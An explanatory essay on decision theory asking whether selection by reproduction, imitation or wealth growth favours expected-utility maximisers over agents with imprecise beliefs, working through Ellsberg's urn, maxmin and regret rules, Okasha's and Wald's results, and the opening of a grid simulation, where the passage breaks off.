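# Does natural or cultural selection favour expected-utility maximisers over agents with imprecise beliefs?

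## What are imprecise beliefs, and what does selection act on?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what their acts will lead to. In the standard account, expected utility theory, an agent has a probability for every event that matters to the choice and a utility for every outcome, which is a number representing how good it is. For each act, the agent weights the utilities by the probabilities and adds them up, then chooses the act with the highest total. Since the middle of the twentieth century, statisticians, economists and philosophers have also worked out rules for agents who do not have a single probability for each event. Many theorists think such agents are irrational, but whether they would survive is a separate question. Ways of choosing can spread through reproduction, imitation or the growth of wealth, and if the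 ones that bring better results spread faster, some will crowd out others.

Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, give a simple example. Someone buying on a black market for the first time has to pay before the seller hands over the goods. Nobody publishes statistics on such deals, so the buyer asks two friends with similar experience. One says that sellers deliver half the time, the other that they deliver nine times in ten, and the buyer cannot tell whose experience is the better guide.

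Suppose the evidence does not fix the probability that a seller will deliver. This situation is called ambiguity. A buyer who settles on one figure, say 0.7, and reasons from there has a precise belief, which assigns one probability to each event the buyer cares about. A buyer who holds only that the chance of delivery lies between 0.5 and 0.9 has an imprecise belief, which is a set of probability distributions, none of which the buyer singles out.

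The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one probability function. The comparison helps to show how the range differs from a hesitant belief of 0.7. If the seller lowers the price a little, a buyer who was exactly indifferent between paying and walking away will now pay. A buyer with the range may still find neither option better, because some committee members still favour walking away.

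### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people do not always base their choices on a single probability for each event is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are blue or yellow in a proportion the chooser does not know. Each of four bets pays the same prize if it wins and nothing otherwise.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
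| I | wins | loses | loses |
| II | loses | wins | loses |
| III | wins | loses | wins |
| IV | loses | wins | wins |

Many people choose I over II, and many of the same people choose IV over III. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers I to II must think red more likely than blue, so *r* > *b*. One who prefers IV to III must have *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*. No probabilities satisfy both conditions. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the pattern either, since all four bets have the same two possible payoffs.

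A set of probabilities makes sense of these choices. Red has a chance of exactly 1/3, while blue could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. Bet I wins with a known chance of 1/3, while the chance for bet II could be as low as 0. Bet IV wins with a known chance of 2/3, while the chance for bet III could be as low as 1/3. People choose the known chance both times, a pattern economists call ambiguity aversion. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described this behaviour as "deliberate and orderly". On his account, people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates imply, without actually expecting the worst.

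The pattern is common but far from universal. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets, one with a known 1/3 chance of paying and two with unknown chances. A model in which people weigh the worst and best cases over a range of probabilities better explained the choices of 42.9 per cent of them, while a model with one fixed probability distribution did better for 44.8 per cent.

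### Rules for acting on a set of probabilities

A buyer who holds a range of probabilities for delivery must still choose what to do. In this example, the buyer can pay in full, leave a deposit, walk away, or bet with a third party that the seller will default. The payoffs are illustrative and in units of utility. The buyer's set of probabilities, *B*, contains every probability of delivery *p* from 0.5 to 0.9.

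| Act | Seller delivers | Seller defaults | Expected utility at 0.7 | Lowest expected utility | Largest distribution regret | Largest realisation regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 20 | 0 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Leave a deposit | 17 | 6 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Walk away | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Bet on default | 0 | 18 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |

Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of act *a* in state *s*. The expected utility of *a* under *p* is

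EU(*a*, *p*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over the states.

An expected-utility (EU) maximiser has a single probability *p* and takes the act with the highest EU(*a*, *p*). It walks away if *p* is below about 0.64, leaves a deposit if *p* is between 0.64 and 0.67, and pays in full at anything higher, including 0.7.

Maxmin, which planners of a cautious temper may recognise, is the rule of maximising the worst case:

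choose *a* to maximise the minimum, over *p* in *B*, of EU(*a*, *p*).

Paying in full has a worst case of 10, at the 0.5 end of the range. Walking away is worth 13 whatever happens, so the maxmin buyer walks away. The worst case here is the lowest expected utility over the set, not the worst outcome, though the two would coincide if the set held every probability from 0 to 1.

Regret rules use a different yardstick, the amount an act might forgo. Distribution regret compares an act with the best act for someone who knew the true odds:

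choose *a* to minimise the maximum, over *p* in *B*, of [the highest EU(*a*′, *p*) of any act *a*′ − EU(*a*, *p*)].

If the true chance is 0.9, walking away is worse than paying in full by 18 − 13 = 5. If it is 0.5, paying in full is worse than walking away by 13 − 10 = 3. Leaving a deposit is never worse than the best option by more than 2.1, so the distribution-regret minimiser does that.

Realisation regret compares an act with the best act for someone who knew the outcome itself, and then takes the expected shortfall:

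choose *a* to minimise the maximum, over *p* in *B*, of Σ *p*(*s*) · [the highest *u*(*a*′, *s*) of any act *a*′ − *u*(*a*, *s*)].

By this rule the buyer walks away, with a largest regret of 6.8. No buyer following any of these rules would take the side bet, but it raises the payoff against which regret is measured if the seller defaults. Without it, the realisation-regret minimiser would leave a deposit instead, because the largest regrets would be 5 for the deposit, 6.3 for walking away and 6.5 for paying in full. The distribution-regret minimiser's choice would stay the same, because the side bet is not the best act at any odds in the range. Realisation regret often leads to the same act as maxmin. Galeazzi and Rich found so much overlap in games that they dropped the realisation-regret type from that part of their simulations, to avoid effectively counting one type twice.

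Maximality is more permissive:

reject *a* only if some act *a*′ has EU(*a*′, *p*) > EU(*a*, *p*) for every *p* in *B*.

Maximality rules out the side bet, which is worth at most 9, because walking away is always worth 13. The other three acts remain, because the ranking of each pair reverses somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, applied this rule and several others to six bets on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Four of the six bets survived maximality. Maxmin selected a bet that pays 2.35 on heads or tails. That bet is not the best at any single probability in the range, so maxmin is not simply EU maximisation with a pessimistic probability. An agent who chose one of the other bets with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8 would have a higher expected payoff, 2.4, whichever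 way the coin landed. Maximality's drawback is that it often leaves the choice open, and the philosopher Adam Elga has objected that this freedom can let an agent refuse two bets that together guarantee a profit.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent has a set of candidate probabilities and also a probability over the candidates. The buyer might give each friend's figure a weight of one half. Paying in full has an expected utility of either 10 or 18, depending on which friend is right, the deposit either 11.5 or 15.9, and walking away 13 in both cases. The agent dislikes variation across these expected utilities, much as a risk-averse investor dislikes variation in returns. Before averaging them, it therefore applies a curved function that makes a fall count for more than an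 equal rise.

How much this matters depends on how curved the function is. If it is a straight line, the buyer again values paying in full at its average of 14 and, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out, the agent's choices are indistinguishable from an EU maximiser's. If the function replaces each figure *x* by −1/*x*, paying in full is as good as a sure 12.9 and the deposit is as good as a sure 13.3, so the buyer leaves a deposit. As the dislike of variation grows without limit, the agent's behaviour approaches maxmin and the buyer walks away.

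In the smooth model, the candidate probabilities represent the agent's beliefs and the curve represents its tastes. Maxmin doesn't separate the two, so a wider set could reflect thinner evidence or a more cautious character. The two kinds of agent would also behave differently in the asset experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed. A maxmin agent would hold equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets over a range of prices, while a smooth agent would do so only at isolated prices.

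### Fitness and inheritance

A rule of choice can evolve only if agents use different rules, the rules pass from one period to the next, and each rule's spread depends on its payoff. That payoff is fitness, which may differ from what the agent wants. An EU maximiser who cares about comfort might have few children, and selection would then work against its goals rather than its way of handling probability. Galeazzi and Rich set utility equal to fitness for every type except an altruistic one, which also counts the other player's fitness, so that selection is mostly between rules rather than goals.

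The standard model of the spread is the replicator dynamics. A type's share of the population grows in proportion to its payoff relative to the average:

new share = old share × (the type's payoff ÷ the population's average payoff).

Suppose half of a population of buyers are EU maximisers who settle on 0.7 and pay in full, and the other half are maxmin agents who walk away. If sellers deliver 80 per cent of the time, paying in full earns 16 on average and walking away earns 13, so the population average is 14.5. After one step, the share of EU maximisers rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 16 ÷ 14.5, or about 0.55, and after a second step it reaches about 0.60. If sellers deliver only 60 per cent of the time, paying in full earns 12, and after one step the maxmin agents have 52 per cent. Which type gains share depends on whether sellers deliver more or less often than the break-even rate of 65 per cent.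 Both delivery rates are within the range that the friends' evidence allowed, and neither type's belief contradicted that evidence.

Biological reproduction is the simplest form of inheritance. Offspring use their parent's rule, and agents who earn more leave more offspring. In the simulations by Galeazzi and Rich, the agents with the lowest earnings die at the end of each generation, and each newcomer receives a rule at random, with a probability equal to that rule's share of total payoffs. This is an agent-by-agent version of the replicator formula. Newcomers inherit a rule but not a specific probability. Each EU maximiser draws a single probability at random from the set, while the maxmin and regret types use the whole set, so in the trade above some EU maximisers would refuse and others would pay the full price.

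Imitation can change the shares of rules by the same formula without births or deaths, provided agents occasionally copy someone else's rule and copy others in proportion to their success. But an imitator usually sees what a neighbour did and earned, and seldom the reasoning behind it. A buyer may pick up the habit of refusing strangers from a maxmin neighbour without coming to hold a range of probabilities.

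Selection through wealth does not require copying. Each investor keeps to one rule and reinvests the proceeds, and a rule's share is the fraction of all wealth invested according to it. Suppose two investors begin with equal wealth, and one earns 16 per cent while the other earns 13. The first then holds 1.16 ÷ (1.16 + 1.13), or about 50.7 per cent of the total, which is the replicator formula again with growth factors in place of offspring. Which rule is fitter can differ across the three channels. A rule that makes people rich need not give them more children, and one that produces rare but very large wins may attract imitators while ruining most of the investors who use it.

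### The same acts from different beliefs

The replicator formula has no term for beliefs. Beliefs affect fitness only through acts, and acts affect it only through payoffs. Two agents with different beliefs can therefore have the same fitness, either because they choose the same act or because their different acts have the same payoff.

The maxmin buyer declines the trade, and so does an EU maximiser who believes the friend with the lower figure and settles on a probability of 0.5. Both earn 13 and multiply at the same rate, so selection cannot favour one over the other as long as this trade is the only choice they face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that an agent with imprecise beliefs will often act more or less as one with precise beliefs would. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to belief. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* distinguishes the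 judgements of plausibility that go into a decision from any probability that an observer could use to rationalise the decision afterwards. An observer could correctly describe the maxmin buyer's act by assigning the buyer a probability of 0.5, even though the buyer does not hold that precise belief.

No single probability function lets an EU maximiser who takes the bets at face value make both of Ellsberg's choices. But agents who choose differently can still earn the same payoffs. Suppose the urns vary, and blue and yellow are equally common on average. Over many urns, a bet on blue then wins as often as a bet on red. People who make Ellsberg's choices earn the same on average as people who make the opposite ones, so the replicator dynamics do not change their shares of the population.

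An agent with a precise belief can also be ambiguity averse, which makes it even harder to infer beliefs from behaviour. *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion* (Halevy and Feltkamp, 2005) starts from the observation that everyday risks tend to come in bundles. A used-car buyer, for example, faces possible repairs to many parts, and the chance of each depends on the car's condition, which the buyer doesn't know. The paper's example uses two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black, the other with an unknown mix. Alice considers every mix in the second urn equally likely, which is a precise belief. She bets on a colour, and two balls are drawn, with the first replaced before the second draw. She wins $100 for each ball that matches her colour.

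From the known urn, Alice wins nothing with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2 and $200 with probability 1/4. From the unknown urn, each of these results has a probability of about 1/3, because a mix that makes her likely to win one draw makes her likely to win the other too. Both urns pay $100 on average, but winnings from the unknown urn vary more, so Alice prefers the known urn if she is averse to risk. She prefers it even if she thinks it only slightly possible that the draws come in pairs, because she would be indifferent between the urns if there were a single draw.

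Halevy and Feltkamp suggest that people facing the single draw in Ellsberg's experiment apply a rule that evolved for bundled risks. They prove that the rule is rational where risks are bundled, but they do not model a population in which it spreads. Their example still shows that ambiguity-averse behaviour does not imply imprecise beliefs. Agents with precise beliefs can also make Ellsberg's choices because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the odds, or because of differences in long-run growth rates when a whole population shares the same luck.

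Agents can also have imprecise beliefs without making Ellsberg's pair of choices. A distribution-regret minimiser who allows blue any chance from 0 to 2/3 is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue in Ellsberg's urn, because choosing either bet over the other could lower the chance of winning by as much as 1/3. Betting on red does so if all sixty balls are blue, and betting on blue does so if none are. The same arithmetic makthe agent indifferent between bets III and IV. A realisation-regret minimiser with the same set of probabilities prefers blue to red. Someone who bets on red misses out whenever a blue ball is drawn, which could have a chance as high as 2/3, while someone who bets on blue misses out when a red ball is drawn, which has a chance of only 1/3. If selection favoured Ellsberg's choices, it would work against both these agents as well as ordinary EU maximisers,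 while a smooth-model agent could prosper.

### Two meanings of "resolving uncertainty"

Writers on this subject use "resolving uncertainty" for two different events. In one, the buyer learns a fact about the world, which may be the outcome of a single trade or the probability behind such outcomes. The buyer learns the outcome when the goods arrive or fail to arrive, and learns the sellers' delivery rate by watching several hundred trades. Both kinds of fact can be private or shared. One seller's dishonesty hurts one buyer, whereas a police raid that closes the market hurts every buyer on the same day.

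In the other, an agent gets from a set of probabilities to an act. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) describes this as completing an incomplete ranking, which contains only the comparisons on which every probability in the set agrees. In the trade, these comparisons place the side bet below everything else and leave the other three acts unranked. The buyer still has to act, and can fill the gaps in more than one way. If the buyer prefers the certain option unless every probability favours the uncertain one, and keeps the ranking complete, transitive and continuous, the result is maxmin. If the completed ranking must instead satisfy the independence axiom (mixing two acts with the same third act must not change their order), the buyer uses a single probability from the set and maximises EU.

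Picking 0.7 from the range doesn't change the buyer's evidence or anything about the sellers, and neither does applying maxmin to the range. The buyer's fitness depends on the resulting act and on what the sellers then do.

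## Why expect selection to favour precise probabilities and expected utility?

If fitness depends only on acts and their results, selection should favour the rule that picks the best acts. On the standard account, that rule is to maximise expected utility.

1. Agents differ in their rules of choice, and the rules pass from one period to the next.
2. A rule spreads faster the higher the payoffs of the agents who use it.
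3. In a stable environment, the rule with the highest expected fitness spreads fastest.
4. An agent with that rule behaves like an EU maximiser who has a precise belief and updates it on the evidence.
5. Selection therefore leaves a population of EU maximisers with precise beliefs.

Robson and Robalino (2025) write in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* that when gambles are statistically independent across individuals, those who maximise the right form of expected utility will "numerically swamp" those who do not. Premise 3 can fail without that independence, when a whole population shares the same luck. For that reason Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, disagrees with several others who see expected utility as the natural product of evolution. But the argument has other weak points even when gambles are independent.

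### The best act for each signal

The philosopher Samir Okasha derives premise 4 in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* by asking how an organism's behaviour should depend on signals from its environment. Here, a policy assigns an act to every signal.

To illustrate the derivation, suppose an animal hears either a rustle or silence, and then either forages or hides. A predator is nearby 25 per cent of the time. The animal hears a rustle 80 per cent of the time when a predator is nearby and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't one. Foraging brings 10 units of fitness if there is no predator and 0 if there is one. Hiding brings 5 either way.

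| Policy | Fitness with no predator | Fitness with a predator | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forage | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Forage in silence, hide at a rustle | 9 | 4 | 7.75 |
| Always hide | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hide in silence, forage at a rustle | 6 | 1 | 4.75 |

Each average is the sum of what the animal gains after silence and what it gains after a rustle. Silence with no predator occurs 60 per cent of the time, and silence of any kind 65 per cent, so foraging in silence contributes 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the average and hiding in silence contributes 0.65 × 5 = 3.25. After a rustle, foraging contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and hiding 0.35 × 5 = 1.75. What the animal does after one signal doesn't affect what it gains after the other, so the best policy combines the larger contribution from each. The animal forages in silence and hides after a rustle, for an average of 6 + 1.75 = 7.75.

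An agent that reasoned with probabilities would reach the same policy. It would start with a probability of 1/4 for a predator and, on hearing a rustle, use Bayes' rule to raise this to 0.2 ÷ 0.35, or about 57 per cent. Foraging would then have an expected payoff of about 4.3 and hiding a payoff of 5, so it would hide.

Okasha's general proof covers any finite number of states, signals and acts. Write *V*(*a*, *s*) for the fitness that act *a* brings in state *s*, and *x*(*E*) for the act that policy *x* assigns to signal *E*. The expected fitness of the policy is

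Σ *p*(*E*) · [Σ *p*(*s* | *E*) · *V*(*x*(*E*), *s*)],

where the outer sum runs over signals and the inner one over states. Each signal has its own term, which depends only on the act assigned to that signal. A policy therefore has the highest expected fitness if and only if it picks, for every signal, an act with the highest expected fitness given that signal. Earlier philosophers had shown that an agent who maximises expected utility by its own probabilities ought to update them by Bayes' rule. Okasha's result uses the actual frequencies in the environment instead, and it covers every possible policy, including those of organisms that neither update nor calculate.

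The paper's own example includes an animal that follows a worst-case rule. Each animal learns whether a predator is about, but not whether it is a snake or a leopard. Half the time there is no predator, and staying put then earns 10. A third of the time there is a snake, and a sixth of the time a leopard. Climbing a tree earns 4 against a snake and 0 against a leopard, while fleeing earns 1 and 2. The Bayesian animal climbs when it learns a predator is about, since two predators in three are snakes. The worst-case animal flees, because fleeing never earns less than 1. On average, the Bayesian animal earns 6.33, the worst-case animal earns 5.67, and an animal that ignores the signal and always stays put earns 5. If the Bayesian and worst-case types start out equally common and multiply at these rates, the Bayesian type will outnumber the worst-case type by about nine to one after twenty generations.

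This comparison is somewhat unfair to imprecise beliefs, because Okasha's worst-case animal in effect uses maxmin with every probability from 0 to 1 in its set. Suppose instead that a maxmin animal puts the chance that a predator is a snake between 0.5 and 0.9. Climbing then has an expected payoff of at least 2, while the expected payoff of fleeing could be as low as 1.1. This animal also climbs, so it multiplies as fast as the Bayesian one.

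### The complete class theorem

Okasha's proof relies on the true frequencies, but a theorem from statistics supports a similar conclusion without them. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In the table above, following the signal dominates doing the reverse, because it earns 9 rather than 6 when there is no predator and 4 rather than 1 when there is one. No policy or random mixture of policies dominates any of the other three, which statisticians therefore call admissible.

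Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under weak conditions any decision procedure can be replaced, without doing worse in any state, by one that is optimal for some prior (an assignment of probabilities made before seeing the evidence). *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives the modern form of the result, that every admissible rule is optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules. The essay *Complete Class* treats this as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the usual axioms and betting arguments. The result is appealing for a theory of selection because a dominated policy never does better than the policy that dominates it, however often each state occurs.

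*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) explains the theorem geometrically. Each of the animal's policies is a point on a graph, with its payoff without a predator on one axis and its payoff with one on the other. Mixing policies at random fills in the area between the points. The admissible policies lie on the outer edge of this area, and one can draw a straight line through any point on that edge with the whole area on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and those weights are the prior.

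But an admissible rule may be optimal for more than one prior. Always foraging is optimal for any prior that puts the chance of a predator below 0.2, following the signal is optimal for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8, and always hiding is optimal for any prior above 0.8. *On Experiments* (2025) describes picking an admissible rule as equivalent to picking a prior, yet an observer who sees an animal follow the signal cannot tell which prior between 0.2 and 0.8 it has, or whether it has one at all. *Admissibility and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* also identifies admissible estimators that are optimal for uncountably many priors.

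The theorem also leaves open whether the prior is any good. Always hiding is admissible, but where predators are nearby a quarter of the time, an animal that does it gets 5 while its rivals get 7.75. The theorem doesn't separate expected utility from worst-case planning either. A maxmin animal with no idea how common predators are will always hide, and so will an EU maximiser that is nearly sure a predator is there. *What finite additivity can add to decision theory* proves more generally that, in problems with a limit on how well an agent can do, there is always a "least favourable" prior for which every worst-case rule is optimal.

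The proof allows agents to randomise. A maxmin agent that compares only the pure options on offer can choose a dominated one, as in Troffaes's coin-bet example. Selection could act against agents that make such choices.

The theorem also assumes continuity and compactness. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) points out that in problems without them, some admissible procedures are not optimal for any ordinary prior. Conversely, a policy can be optimal for a prior and still be dominated. For example, an animal certain that there are no snakes would be indifferent between two nests that differ only in whether snakes can reach them, so it might choose the exposed one.

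### Firms that fail to maximise

Economists have applied similar reasoning to businesses. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that it hardly matters how a firm reaches its decisions. If its habits lead it to act as an informed profit maximiser would, it will prosper and expand. Otherwise it will lose resources and survive only with outside help. Economists can then treat the surviving firms as maximisers, even if their managers never calculate marginal costs. Friedman compared these firms to expert billiard players, who play as if they knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. The players don't do these calculations, but they would not be experts if their shots differed much from what the formulas recommend.

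Three years earlier, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) had reached a weaker conclusion, that a firm survives if it makes a profit, even if not the largest possible. The firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. In one of Alchian's examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers on it chose it by chance. An onlooker might mistakenly credit them with foresight.

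Alchian did not think "maximise profits" was a meaningful instruction under uncertainty, because each act leads to a distribution of possible profits, and the act with the higher average may also have the wider spread. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists praise his paper as the revival of their tradition, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, combine both readings. They argue that firms cannot operate as rational maximisers, but that markets "adopt" the firms that fit, so economists can still make useful predictions.

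Alchian's version of the argument supports precise beliefs much less than Friedman's does. A firm whose managers plan for the worst over a range of probabilities will stay in business as long as its rivals do no better, though it might not survive the tougher competition in financial markets. Luck further weakens the link between a firm's decision rule and its profits. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. A firm's age is therefore poor evidence that its rule is good, and Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more often profits will go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

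### Behaving like a maximiser and being one

Premise 4 is about behaviour, but the conclusion is about the kind of agent that survives. An animal that hides when it hears a rustle may be weighing an internal estimate of the danger against the value of food, or it may just have a reflex. Okasha stresses that many simple animals adjust to signals and presumably have no belief-like states. An organism that starts with the correct probabilities, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility will follow the best policy, but so will some other kinds of organism.

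Some theorists would deny that there is a gap. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard axioms, derived an agent's probabilities from its choices, and most economists still understand probabilities this way. On that view, an animal that behaves like an EU maximiser with a precise belief has a precise belief. The conclusion then stands, but it is much less interesting, because a maxmin animal that follows the signal would also count as having a precise belief. The argument would no longer give any reason to expect selection to favour one kind of agent over the other.

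Robson and Robalino take the opposite view of utility, though not of probability. They argue from neuroscience that the brain represents utility as measurable neural activity, and that this activity drives choice rather than just describing it. Even if they are right, maxmin and regret rules need utilities too, so an animal could have a precise signal for the value of food without assigning a single probability to meeting a predator.

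Friedman's aim was prediction, so none of this would have troubled him. He thought that asking businessmen about their decisions was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long. He was also willing to change his description of firms to suit the problem. He expected cigarette makers to respond to a tax increase as if they were perfect competitors, but the same assumption would have wrongly predicted their response to wartime price controls.

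The selection argument has to be stricter, because an agent with a precise belief must use the same probability from one choice to the next. A maxmin agent acts as if its probability changes with the choice it faces. The black-market buyer with a range from 0.5 to 0.9 acts as if the probability is 0.5 when deciding whether to pay, and 0.9 when offered a bet on default. Each choice on its own looks like expected utility maximisation, and only a series of choices could reveal the difference or disadvantage the agent.

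### A precise belief can be wrong

Okasha's proof shows that selection favours agents who maximise under the true frequencies, but a precise belief can be false. In the snake-and-leopard example, an animal that updates and maximises flawlessly but is convinced that only 30 per cent of predators are snakes would flee. Its fitness would be 5.67, the same as that of the worst-case animal.

Whether precise or imprecise agents do better then depends on how good their beliefs are. In the example of the animal that hears a rustle, suppose that the true frequency of predators is 0.25, but the evidence only places it between 0.1 and 0.5. A maxmin animal with that range follows the signal and earns 7.75. Each EU maximiser settles on a single frequency, with every value in the range equally likely. A quarter of them settle on a figure below 0.2 and always forage, so EU maximisers average about 7.69.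 If the range instead runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the maxmin animal always hides and earns 5, while the EU maximisers average about 7.4.

Okasha suggests that selection could give organisms accurate beliefs, since they can inherit information about their surroundings. Robson and Robalino show why inherited information can be more reliable than personal experience. In their example, one option produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and otherwise one, while another produces two with probability 1/3 and otherwise one. An individual who tries each option once and then commits to the one that did better, choosing at random after a tie, picks the worse option a third of the time. An inherited preference for the better option is always right, because it reflects the results of a great many ancestors.

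The same authors also explain that this stops working where local conditions are too new or too short-lived for selection to have fitted a response to them. Since conditions may be like this, it is better for selection to build in the value of outcomes and let individuals estimate the probabilities. This is a problem for the argument that selection favours precise beliefs. Inherited frequencies can be trusted where conditions have stayed the same for many generations, but ambiguity is most likely where conditions have changed. Unless individuals can learn the frequencies quickly, selection has no accurate belief to favour in the situations where precise and imprecise agents differ.

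### The price of calculation and the supply of rules

Calculation uses resources. The animal that hears rustles gains only 0.25 more by following the signal than by always foraging. If the brain tissue for weighing probabilities uses more than that, the animal that always forages will outbreed the one that calculates, and an animal that hides at a rustle by a reflex needing few resources could outbreed both. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues have long argued that simple rules of thumb can produce adaptive behaviour with much less effort than optimising.

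The work of checking beliefs for consistency grows quickly with their number. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, note that comparing *n* beliefs pair by pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 checks, or 11,175 for 150 beliefs. Pairwise checks would still miss a contradiction that arises only when three beliefs are taken together, and checking all 150 together with a truth table would take about 10⁴⁵ rows, even if each were a simple yes-or-no proposition. But this is not an argument for imprecise beliefs as such, because a maxmin agent has to find each option's worst case over a whole set of probabilities before it can rank its options, which usually takes more work than computing a single expectation.

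Selection can also favour only rules that some agent already follows. If no Bayesian animal had ever appeared among the snakes and leopards, the worst-case type would have displaced the type that ignores the signal and taken over the population. Alchian argued similarly that success among firms is selected from the actions they actually try. He added that gradual improvement can get stuck. A near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of its rock, but it might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

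Vromen's *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* raised this kind of objection to Robson's earlier work. Vromen granted that the best available alternative wins, but the result still depends on which alternatives existed at the start, what their bearers could do and what selection rewarded. Vromen also found no evidence that our ancestors ever faced problems like the repeated gambles in Robson's models. The objection applies to the animals above too, because the best policy is easy to find in a world with only two possible acts, and nobody knows how much of the ancestral environment was like that.

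### Does incoherence cost anything?

Expected utility is appealing partly because agents who violate its axioms seem bound to suffer for it. Supporters of ecological rationality question this. They judge a rule by how well it serves an agent in a given environment, so incoherence matters to them only where it actually harms the agent.

Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of those costs. In theory, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay for one swap after another and end up with the original item and less money, a trap known as a money pump. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps showed a person falling into the trap repeatedly. They also reviewed 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which, for example, people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four tested whether the reversals cost anything. Finally,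 they asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples. Members suggested ten studies, only one of which warranted a closer look.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show that it is harmless. The few direct tests give the selection argument some support. In one experiment, a third of choices were reversals at first. When the experimenters traded against inconsistent participants, the rate halved after three rounds and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. People gave up their inconsistency once it lost them money, and selection would act in roughly the same way against a rule that lost fitness like this. The argument fails where nobody exploits the inconsistency.

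Coherence may also bring few benefits. In a study of 125 academics, nearly all economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with the accuracy of those beliefs, and the most consistent person had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, of more than 800 people and 72 problems, those whose choices violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average.

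A useful rule sometimes produces inconsistent choices. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, describes a car buyer who goes by price unless the prices are close, and then by safety. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. If "close" means within $1,000, the buyer picks A over B and B over C for safety, but C over A for price. The essay says that the buyer gives up some coherence for greater accuracy.

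Arkes and colleagues also cite a biological model in which an animal must avoid starving or being eaten over the winter. It chooses between feeding patches that differ in food and danger, and at middling energy reserves the choices that maximise its fitness are intransitive in the same way. The fittest animal can therefore count as irrational if the transitivity axiom is applied to its single choices. The model does not refute premise 3, because the animal's policy as a whole still has the highest expected fitness. It also does not involve ambiguity, since all the probabilities are known.

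None of these cases involved agents with imprecise beliefs, and a maxmin agent's ranking of options is transitive anyway. Whether its caution puts it at a disadvantage is a separate question. For Galeazzi and Rich, the relevant question is whether the agent can expect to lose in the situations it actually meets, not whether someone could in principle expose it to a sure loss. They add that judgements of ecological rationality are always relative to particular rivals and a particular environment. By that standard, the maxmin animal with the narrow range does better than the average EU maximiser, and the one with the wide range does far worse.

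## Which rule wins when each agent decides alone?

Anyone can adjust an example like the animal that hears rustles to favour either rule, so a fairer test needs many problems that nobody picked for their results. Galeazzi and Rich had a computer generate such problems and let a population of agents evolve on them. In the simplest version, an agent's payoff depends only on its own act and the state of the world. Imprecise types did better in other versions, where agents play games with each other.

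### Five rules on a grid

The program lays out a 20-by-20 grid whose opposite edges join, so that no agent is at a border. Each of the 400 cells holds a decision problem with 3, 5 or 7 acts and as many states as acts. For every combination of act and state, the program draws a payoff between 0 and 100. It also gives the cell a random set *B* of probability distributions over the states, and draws one member of *B* as the true distribution.

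The 200 agents occupy half of the cells. Five types start in equal numbers: EU maximisers, maxmin agents, the two kinds of regret minimiser, and a control type that acts at random.

1. Each agent chooses an act for the problem in its cell. The maxmin and regret types use the whole of *B*, and each EU maximiser uses one member drawn at random.
2. The program draws a state from the cell's true distribution, and the agent collects the payoff.
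3. Each agent moves to an empty neighbouring cell, and the next round begins.
4. After 50 rounds, the 10 per cent of agents with the lowest total payoffs die. Newcomers replace them, and the rules that earned more in total get more of the newcomers.
5. The run stops when only one type is left, or after 500 generations.

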